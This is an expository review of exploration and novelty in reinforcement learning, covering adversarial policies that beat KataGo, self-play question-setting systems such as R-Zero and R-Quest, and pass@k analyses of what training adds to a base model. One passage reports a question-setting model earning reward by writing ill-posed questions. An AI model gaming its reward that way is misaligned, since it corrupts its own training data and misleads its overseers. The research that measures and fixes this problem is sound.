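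*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally while processing a text. Its elliptical bonus, in the standard form, is

$$b(h)=\sqrt{h^{\top}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i h_ih_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}h},$$

where $h$ represents the new text, the $h_i$ represent earlier ones, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The bonus is large if $h$ points in a direction that few earlier texts share. If each kind of text had its own direction and all vectors had length 1, the bonus would be $1/\sqrt{\lambda+N}$, which is almost the ordinary count bonus. The reference depends on which texts go into the sum. Including every text so far gives the whole history, and including only the latest batch gives something close to the current policy. If the hidden states come from a model that is still training, old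 texts can also look new because their vectors have moved.

The television problem also applies to language models. Ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form $10^{50}$ sequences, so a model can always produce something it has never written before. It can also reword an old argument or add code that does nothing. *Count Counts* (2025), which estimates counts for reasoning paths, had to filter its novelty bonus. For example, it excludes Python code from the calculation in mathematics tasks without tools. It also averages over the remaining tokens so that an answer doesn't earn more just by being longer, and it warns that a bonus on every step can lead to aimless exploration. Using embeddings to measure novelty reduces the reward for rewording, but only to the extent that they place paraphrases close together.

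Because a model can raise its novelty score in these ways, the score is poor evidence that exploration helped. Accuracy on separate problems is better evidence, although it doesn't show whether the model has found solutions its base model couldn't reach. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tests accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Its method separates exploration from the training of the final model, called the student, and computes novelty by applying RND to hidden states in each layer. The method consistently outperformed DAPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training, whichever novelty bonus it used. The student outperformed the base model even when the bonus had a very large weight.

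The paper compares the method with DAPO plus a novelty bonus added directly to the reward, and with DAPO trained for four times as many steps, to check whether the bonus or the extra computation alone could explain the gain. It also tests general knowledge, logic and instruction following, because pressure to explore could damage abilities that the reward doesn't cover. The method worked with several different bonuses, so its success is only weak evidence about which of them measures novelty best.

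## Judging what is new to a self-play agent

A self-play agent meets some unfamiliar situations without seeking them out, because its opponent changes whenever it does. The agent's state visitation distribution depends on both players, so we can write it as $d^{\pi,\sigma}$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\sigma$ is the opponent's. An agent that plays only its current self collects data only from $d^{\pi,\pi}$. After millions of such games, a new opponent can still lead it into unfamiliar states within a few moves, even though the rules, the board and the agent's own policy are the same as in training.

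A reference distribution for a self-play agent therefore has to include a set of opponents. If opponent $\sigma_i$ has weight $w_i$, the reference is $\sum_i w_i\,d^{\pi,\sigma_i}$. The weights affect both what counts as new and whether the agent learns anything lasting.

### Going in circles at rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In each round, two self-play agents each switch to the move that does best against their own reference. The first agent's reference is only its latest version. The second agent uses the average of all its past versions and breaks ties in favour of the move it has played least.

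| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against latest version | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| Best against whole history | Rock | Paper | Paper | Scissors | Scissors | Scissors | Rock | Rock | Rock |

The first agent cycles through the same three moves forever. Each version beats the one before it, so a chart of its win rate against its previous self would look like steady progress. Each opponent differs from the last, but every opponent after round three repeats an earlier one.

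The second agent also keeps changing its move, but the proportions of its moves stabilize. After 1,000 rounds, it has played rock 334 times and the other two moves 333 times each. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, the average approaches an even mix of the three moves, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The latest version still plays a single move that the right opponent always beats, so a player has to choose at random among all the past versions to play the average strategy.

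A pool of opponents that drops its oldest members can slow the cycle without ending it. For example, if the agent responds to the average of its last two versions, it plays each move twice in a row and the cycle takes six rounds instead of three.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a policy is how much the best possible opponent would win against it, beyond what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average payoff to opponent $\sigma$ and $v$ is its payoff under perfect play, then

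$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}u(\sigma,\pi)-v.$$

In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. The second agent's average has an exploitability of 1/9 after nine rounds and 0.001 after 1,000.

The win rate against past selves can fail to show how exploitable a policy is. Against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, "always rock" wins a third of its games, draws a third and loses a third. Choosing evenly at random among the three moves gives the same record on average. But an opponent that notices the pattern in "always rock" can win every game by playing paper, while no opponent can beat the random policy on average.

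Exploitability is a better test of how an agent handles new opponents because it is a maximum over every possible opponent, including those the agent has never met. An opponent that is new to the agent but harmless, such as a beginner who makes strange moves and loses, doesn't raise exploitability.

The maximum is hard to find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that it can be calculated exactly only in some small games, and Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states. But one can freeze the agent and train an adversary to beat it, and the adversary's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. In a fair game scored as above, an adversary that wins 97% of its games and loses the rest shows that exploitability is at least 0.94. If the adversary fails, we learn very little, since a better one might succeed.

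### Widening the set of opponents

The usual way to widen the reference is to keep frozen copies of the agent's past versions and have the agent play some games against them. This works in rock-paper-scissors because the past versions soon cover every strategy between them. In a larger game, there may be strategies that no past version ever used.

League training adds opponents trained to find an agent's weaknesses. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main agents played against themselves and against frozen players from the league, with more games against those they tended to lose to. Separate "exploiter" agents trained to beat the main agents or the league as a whole, and frozen copies of the exploiters joined the pool. An exploiter only has to bring about situations that the main agents handle badly,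 so that those situations enter the main agents' training data, and it can do this without being a good all-round player.

Wang and colleagues' results show that plain self-play can miss weaknesses in an agent. They suggest that such populations may be more robust, but would require more computation.

### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes attacks on KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned by self-play. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move. The paper estimates that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

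The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions, then stronger ones as it started to win, and then versions with more search.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing too early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

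They trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched version at 10 million visits, a setting at which one move can take more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

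The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The network's value estimate gives no useful warning, as with the Amidar agent that stood still while predicting plenty of reward.

This adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats human professionals. Amateurs, KataGo and the adversary therefore form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer as players of real games get stronger. That may be true when all the players are trying to play well, but KataGo's strength didn't protect it from an adversary that wasn't trying to.

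People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against several Go programs. The adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

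### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions from this training run and two defences of their own. In the first, they alternately trained a defender and an adversary for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

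| Defence | Original adversary's win rate | Retrained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 0 of 50 games (32 visits) | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine-round arms race | A few per cent | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The first row combines a KataGo version from May 2023 with a stronger one from May 2024. The visit counts are KataGo's. In all three rows, the retrained adversary won with a variant of the ring attack.

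The arms race is the clearest case of an agent that does well against past opponents but still has a weakness. Given enough search, the final defender usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. Yet the adversary from the last round won 42% of games, and a new one that had never played the intermediate defenders won 81% at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The defence did make attacks harder, as the new adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

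The transformer result rules out the explanation that convolutional networks process the board too locally to detect a ring. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They didn't train a Go program in a league to test this. KataGo has continued to train since 2024, so these win rates may not hold for its current version.

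### In what sense the Go positions were out of distribution

The board and the rules of Go were the same as in training. Only the opponent, which is part of a self-play agent's environment, had changed.

Every ring position arose through legal moves, so these states are reachable, unlike the edited Amidar boards. KataGo's own moves help build the ring, and the positions are on-policy for KataGo when it plays this opponent. "The states the current policy visits" is therefore an incomplete description in a two-player game, because the opponent also affects which states are visited.

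KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups rarely arise when KataGo plays itself, so it doesn't have enough data to learn them well. The network had learned a lot about ordinary races between groups to capture each other, but too little of this carried over to rings. By the density ratio used to measure coverage, the mismatch was still large after the first defence. If games with rings make up 0.08% of the training data and an adversary brings about a ring in every game, such games are up to 1,250 times as common against that adversary as in training.

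Adding some examples of a new kind of position to the training data doesn't make the agent familiar with every position of that kind. The developer lists many ways in which rings differ, such as their size, the space inside them and the state of the groups they enclose. These differences combine in an enormous number of ways, and an adversary needs only one combination that the network misjudges. People see the variants as the same trick and find them about equally easy to defend against.

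Another attack by Tseng and colleagues shows that an agent can misjudge a position that looks familiar. Their "gift" adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The network's predictions in these positions hardly depend on which superko rule is in force. According to the developer, similar shapes occur reasonably often in normal games, where they are harmless because the moves came in a different order. A detector that compared only the arrangement of stones with past games could therefore easily miss this attack.

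### Language models that set their own questions

In Go, the rules determine who has won. *SPIRAL* (2025) keeps this advantage for language models by training them on zero-sum games. In other recent systems, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them. The question-writer is the solver's opponent, and its questions are the solver's training data. These systems need a way to judge whether a question makes sense, what the right answer is and whether the difficulty is useful.

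*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used Python for the first two. A single model both sets and solves the problems. To set one, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Before accepting a program, the system checks that it runs without errors, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output twice. To solve a problem, the model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python then checks the answer.

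Difficulty depends on the current solver. If the solver succeeds on a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts, the question-setter earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The question-setter gets a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver solves once in eight attempts, and nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. It also sees a few past tasks from a growing store and is told to write something different, so novelty is relative to a sample of its own history.

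Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on mathematics and programming benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, a gain of 10.2 points. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained about 13.

Zhao and colleagues call the model "entirely out-of-distribution" on these benchmarks. They compare the benchmarks with the self-play data, which consist of tasks about programs, inputs and outputs, so they count tests of predicting a program's input or output as in distribution and mathematics problems as out of distribution. The label would be hard to defend relative to the base model's data, because the coding model already scored 80.5% on one of the "out-of-distribution" programming benchmarks before self-play began. The result is good evidence that practice on self-made tasks improves performance on other tasks, but not that the model had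 never been trained on such problems.

### When the solver's votes decide the answer

Most questions can't be checked by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let the solver mark its own work. Two copies of a base model take separate roles. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the question-setter earns

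$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

Three rounds of self-play raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.6 to 49.1. But the accuracy of the official answers, checked against GPT-4o, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Performance eventually dropped at every model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

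Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. In a separate check, the smallest model started getting worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving with 49% right.

A question with no definite answer is another way to split the solver's votes. It can earn the question-setter as much as a hard question, in the same way that static on a television earns a prediction-error bonus. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that this happens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge samples of R-Zero's questions, and the share that were valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter on agreement to remove ill-posed questions. In round five it did the opposite, since only 27.6% of the questions that passed it were valid. (The filter still seems to help overall, because R-Zero's scores were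 lower without it.)

The researchers tested whether invalid questions do harm by training the same base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired in the other. The model scored 46.2 before training and 49.9 after training on the repaired version. Training on the version with invalid questions raised the score only to 46.5, so nearly all of the gain disappeared.

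### New in the batch, old in the history

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so it can't detect reuse from earlier rounds. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that the penalty fell during training even as the question-setter's questions grew more similar to those from earlier rounds. This is similar to the rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each opponent differs from the previous one but repeats an earlier one.

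R-Diverse keeps a memory of past questions and penalises a new one if it is too similar to any single earlier question or to the collection as a whole. It compares questions by translating each into a Python program that solves it, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as a repeat of one about cars and wheels despite the different wording. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training data so that it doesn't forget them. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the average mathematics score reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. In the same comparison, R-Zero reached 49.1, *SPIRAL* 47.0 and *Absolute Zero* 46.4.

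*Questioning the Questions* confirms the problem with a different measure. The five most common types of question made up 17% of a sample of R-Zero's training data in the first round and 69% by the fifth round. The word-overlap measure split the largest type into 22 clusters, so questions of that type received much smaller penalties than they should have.

The paper's remedy, R-Quest, addresses both invalid and repetitive questions. Before self-play starts, the solver learns to reply "invalid" to flawed questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol. During self-play, a question earns a negative reward if the solver rejects it in most of its replies. To check novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match cancels the reward. If a fraction $p$ of the batch is of the same type as the question, its chance of passing is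 about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 10% and 6% when $p$ is 30%.

| | Base model | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score, best round | 46.2 | 49.1 (round 3) | 51.9 (round 10) |
| Mathematics score, round 10 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Correct official answers to valid questions, round 10 | n/a | 2% | 55% |

The two papers score the same base model differently, so R-Quest's 51.9 can't be compared with R-Diverse's 52.6. When Li and colleagues ran both for five rounds, R-Quest's best score was 51.6 and R-Diverse's was 49.8.

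Validity mattered more than novelty for lasting progress. Performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but it declined more mildly without the novelty check and stayed above the base model's. R-Quest compares questions only within a batch, as R-Zero does, and still improved over ten rounds, so remembering all earlier questions isn't always necessary. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because it discouraged harder versions of familiar problems.

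The ten-round result comes from one base model, and R-Quest depends on a much stronger model for its starting examples. Other systems rely on different outside sources. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the question-setter a few questions written by people and mixes human questions into the solver's training. It also describes SPICE, which draws questions and answers from a large collection of documents.

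How long progress lasts varies a lot. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, solvers peaked within about 50 training steps, and later rounds brought little or no improvement. The image-and-text models in *MM-Zero* (2026) were still improving in their fifth round. They could still collapse later, as R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model did after improving for three rounds.

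These scores are all averages over fixed benchmarks, and averages can hide weaknesses. KataGo's average play was superhuman too. A test like the one in Go would freeze the solver and train a new question-setter to find valid questions that the solver gets wrong. Something other than the solver's own votes would have to determine the right answers.

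## Comparing a trained language model with its starting model

When a self-play solver's benchmark score rises, the solver may have learned to solve problems its base model couldn't, or it may solve the same problems more reliably. A rise from 30% to 60% could mean that the model solves twice as many problems, or that it now always solves problems it used to solve half the time. To distinguish these cases, researchers compare the trained model with its base model over many attempts at each problem. They also measure how far training has moved the model's probabilities, because a model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones.

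### Why "new" needs a threshold

The strictest test would call a solution new only if the base model gives it zero probability. By that standard nothing is ever new. A language model turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Powers of $e$ are positive, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite text. (Many samplers discard the least likely tokens, which does create zeros. But then what counts as possible depends on the sampler's settings as well as on the model.)

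A usable test has to ask how often the base model succeeds. Let $s$ be the probability that one response to a question passes the checking program. The probability of at least one success in $k$ independent responses is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

The average of this over a set of questions is called pass@k, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has written $n$ responses to a question and $c$ of them are correct, the usual estimate of its pass@k is

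$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the chance that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ include a correct one.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's empirical support as the set of questions on which it produces at least one verified correct answer within a stated number of samples. The number of samples therefore sets the threshold. If the probability $s$ that a sample is correct is 0.0001, a model gives at least one correct answer in 8,192 samples about 56% of the time, but in 256 samples only about 2.5% of the time. If all 8,192 samples fail, we can say with 95% confidence that $s$ is below 0.00037. If all 256 fail, we can only say that it is below 0.012.

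A question can cross the threshold without the model learning a new way to solve it. Suppose training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 100, so that its probability, $s$, rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0099. The chance of at least one success in 256 samples then rises from 2.5% to 92%. The question has almost certainly entered the model's empirical support, even if the model still chooses among the correct solutions in the same proportions as before.

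### Questions gained and questions lost

Yang Yue and colleagues started the current dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew and sometimes overtook them. On this evidence, training mostly made models more likely to write solutions that their base models could already write.

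Averages like these can hide changes in which questions a model solves. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, a model solved 12 of 50 language questions both before and after training, but only ten of those questions were the same. They therefore classify each question as "preservation" if both the base and trained models solve it, "expansion" if only the trained model does, "shrinkage" if only the base model does, and "out of support" if neither does.

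They used 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other questions, such as coding and science. OLMo-2, the exception in the last row, had only mathematics questions, with 256 samples for each.

| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
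| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Write $P$, $E$, $S$ and $O$ for the four counts, from left to right. Wu and colleagues summarise them with a retention rate, a discovery rate and a net change:

$$\frac{P}{P+S},\qquad \frac{E}{P+E},\qquad \frac{E-S}{P+E+S}.$$

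ProRL-1.5B-v2 has a retention rate of 93%, a discovery rate of 2% and a net change of −5%. A fourth measure, the harmonic mean of retention and discovery, is 0.04 for this model and 0.18 for OLMo-2. OLMo-2 also lost more questions than it gained, so a higher value doesn't mean that the support grew. The discovery rate depends partly on how many questions the starting model hadn't solved. ProRL's starting model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 mathematics questions, and ProRL solved nine of the other 136.

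Some of this turnover is due to chance. If $s$ is 0.0001 for both models, there is about a 49% chance that only one of them will show a success in 8,192 samples each. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it could easily explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but it can't explain 175 against 48.

Allowing more attempts per question can also reverse which model does better. On a puzzle that involves colouring a graph with 20 vertices, ProRL's first version succeeded on 88% of questions at the first attempt and its base model on none. With 4,096 attempts, the base model reached 90% and was still improving. On questions about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% at the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%.

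Wu and colleagues' ProRL comparison uses an unusual base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is a reasoning model already trained on the solutions of a much larger one. The figures of 48 and 175 therefore measure only what the later reinforcement learning added and removed.

The results also depend on the program that checks the answers. Base models often gave right answers in a format that the program rejected, and Wu and colleagues had to rewrite some prompts and answer-reading rules to avoid counting these as failures. The program can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong solution because its final answer is correct. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. A model's answers aren't spread that evenly, but the base model's final answers were more varied than ProRL's,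 with an average entropy of 1.30 nats against 0.66. Some of the 175 lost questions may therefore be ones that the base model had answered correctly only by luck. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would help settle this.

Training does not always cause losses on this scale. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways and took 256 samples per question. Reinforcement learning with DAPO lost more questions than it gained on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning did so on none. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO scored 41% at the first attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36%, but after 256 attempts supervised fine-tuning reached 67% and DAPO 55%. Supervised fine-tuning had the advantage of training on solutions that the model had not written itself.

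### Where solutions disappear

In theory, rewarding correct answers shouldn't remove any questions from the support. Wu and colleagues prove that if training reweighted the base model's responses exactly, every correct answer to a question would become more likely by the same factor, so pass@k could not fall. In practice, though, the model learns only from the responses it happens to sample, and every update changes weights that it uses for all questions.

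In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for where in a solution alternatives disappear. They used Countdown, the number puzzle, because a computer can list every solution. For example, two ways to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 are $4\times7+5-9$ and $4\times9-7-5$. Both begin with "4 ×", which Zhou and Li call an entrance. Other solutions begin with "5 −" or "9 −". They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and collected 320 attempts at each of 150 puzzles.

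| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| After 50 steps | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| After 275 steps | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Whether training expanded the range of puzzles this model could solve depends on which checkpoint it is compared with. Its pass@256 rose from 0.228 in the base model to 0.596 at step 50, then fell to 0.385 later in training. Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format, so much of the early gain probably came from learning to format answers. Zhou and Li therefore measure narrowing from step 50. Of the puzzles solved at that point but not later, 33 stayed unsolved even with 2,048 attempts each.

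On the 58 puzzles the model solved at both steps, the share of solutions it found also fell, from 56% to 29%. Empirical support doesn't reflect this loss, because a puzzle counts as solved whether the model finds one solution or ten.

The probability of solving a puzzle through entrance $b$ is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{solve through }b)=\Pr(\text{begin with }b)\;\Pr(\text{finish correctly}\mid\text{begin with }b).$$

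Zhou and Li tested the second factor by writing the opening for the model, such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, this raised the rate of correct solutions through the chosen entrance from 1.8% to 21%. They also identified 28 entrances that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied those openings, the later model finished correctly 53% of the time, about as often as the earlier one (48%).

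A solution may disappear from a trained model's samples because the model no longer starts it, even though it could still finish it. When the trained model fails a question that its starting model solved, researchers can test for this by supplying the first step.

Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Blending some of the late model's layers with their weights from step 50 raised the share of solutions found from 11% to 15% without lowering pass@1. Splitting the attempts between the two saved models raised the share to 21% but lowered pass@1 from 0.28 to 0.16.

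The pattern also appeared in ordinary mathematics problems, where it is harder to measure because no one can list all the solutions. Zhou and Li had a trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model start from first calculations that its base model had used but that it no longer used itself. It solved 85% of these cases on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 71% on the harder MATH500. The opening isn't the only bottleneck, because longer solutions leave more room for later mistakes.

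How much a model narrows depends on the training recipe. In the Qwen model, the variety of first calculations fell by 30% and pass@64 hardly changed (0.754 to 0.760). In OLMo-3, which had already gone through two other training stages, reinforcement learning reduced that variety by about 10%, and pass@64 rose from 0.784 to 0.828.

### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that results from mathematics don't apply to models that use tools. A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" takes two searches, because the model has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality. They therefore extend pass@k to pass@(k,T), the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts with at most $T$ rounds of interaction in each. Raising $T$ lets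 the model run more searches that use what it found earlier in the same attempt, which raising $k$ doesn't do.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, by reinforcement learning or by imitating expert searches, and tested it on three kinds of questions, 100 of each. The table compares each trained model with the base model after 64 attempts. Models that could search were allowed up to five searches per attempt.

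| Test questions | Reinforcement learning: gained / lost | Imitation: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 3 / 3 | not compared here |
| Two independent searches | 5 / 1 | 5 / 2 |
| Second search depends on the first | 5 / 1 | 3 / 7 |

On the dependent searches, the base model was slightly ahead at the first attempt (36% against 34%), but the model trained by reinforcement learning was ahead after 64 attempts (81% against 77%). This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics, where the base model catches up.

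These counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changed questions would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The contrast with imitation is clearer. Of the ten dependent search questions that only one of the two methods solved, reinforcement learning solved nine. If the methods were equally likely to solve each of these, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. These calculations treat the questions as independent and ignore variation between training runs.

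The definition of capability is a bigger problem. Zhai and colleagues count a question as within a model's capability if pass@(k,T) stays above zero as $k$ grows without limit. Because a softmax gives every text some probability, nearly every question with a correct answer would be within every model's capability, and training could add almost nothing. They measured empirical support at 64 samples instead. A base model that solves a question in 1% of attempts will fail all 64 about 53% of the time. In the graph-colouring puzzle, the base model needed thousands of attempts to approach ProRL, so a gap at 64 doesn't show that the base model would never catch up.

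Zhai and colleagues' own explanation also fits a change in frequency. The base model predicted the trained model's search queries fairly well, but its reasoning about the results less well. Neither model gained much from searching more than twice. They conclude that training shifted probability towards strategies the base model already had, which is compatible with what Yue and colleagues argue for mathematics. The disagreement is partly about whether to call a strategy new when it goes from very rare to usable.

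Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with the rarest successes because it has to sample a correct response before it can learn from one. If every response to a question fails, GRPO has no difference in reward to train on. With $s=0.0001$ and 16 responses per question, only about one group in 625 contains a success.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, get around this by using a teacher model. They first sample the current model up to 256 times on each training problem to find out how hard the problem is for it. The teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the current model can solve, and the current model trains on these solutions before continuing with GRPO. They repeat the cycle three times.

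Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on about 38 that the base models had solved. These counts are approximate because they don't all match the percentages in the same paper. For one model, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86.

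Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 85% for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. If a length limit or a formatting rule lowered the larger model's starting score, part of its improvement could come from learning to meet that requirement.

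Cai and colleagues showed that a model's empirical support can grow substantially, but not that the model's own samples are enough to produce that growth, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Their main comparison also doesn't include a model trained on those solutions without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much the solutions and the reinforcement learning each contributed.

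All these tests concern what is new to a particular base model. Their questions have known answers, which the checking program needs to mark responses. Whether a result is new to humanity is a separate question. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). The result was new to mathematics, but only sampling that model's base model on the same problem could show how often the base model would have found it.

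### Distance from the base model and forgetting

Test results are evidence only about the questions tested. A model that improves at mathematics may get worse at following instructions or refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can test every old ability. A warning sign that needs only data from the new task would help.

*RL's Razor* proposes the KL divergence of the base model $\pi_0$ from the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

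$$\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

The main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with many settings for each. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the GRPO-trained model kept much more of its earlier performance on unrelated benchmarks.

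A smaller experiment compared many explanations for forgetting. A network learned to recognise pictures of clothes and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could label the digits in many different ways and still get a perfect score. A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, compared with 93% for the divergence in the opposite direction and 58% for the best measure of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

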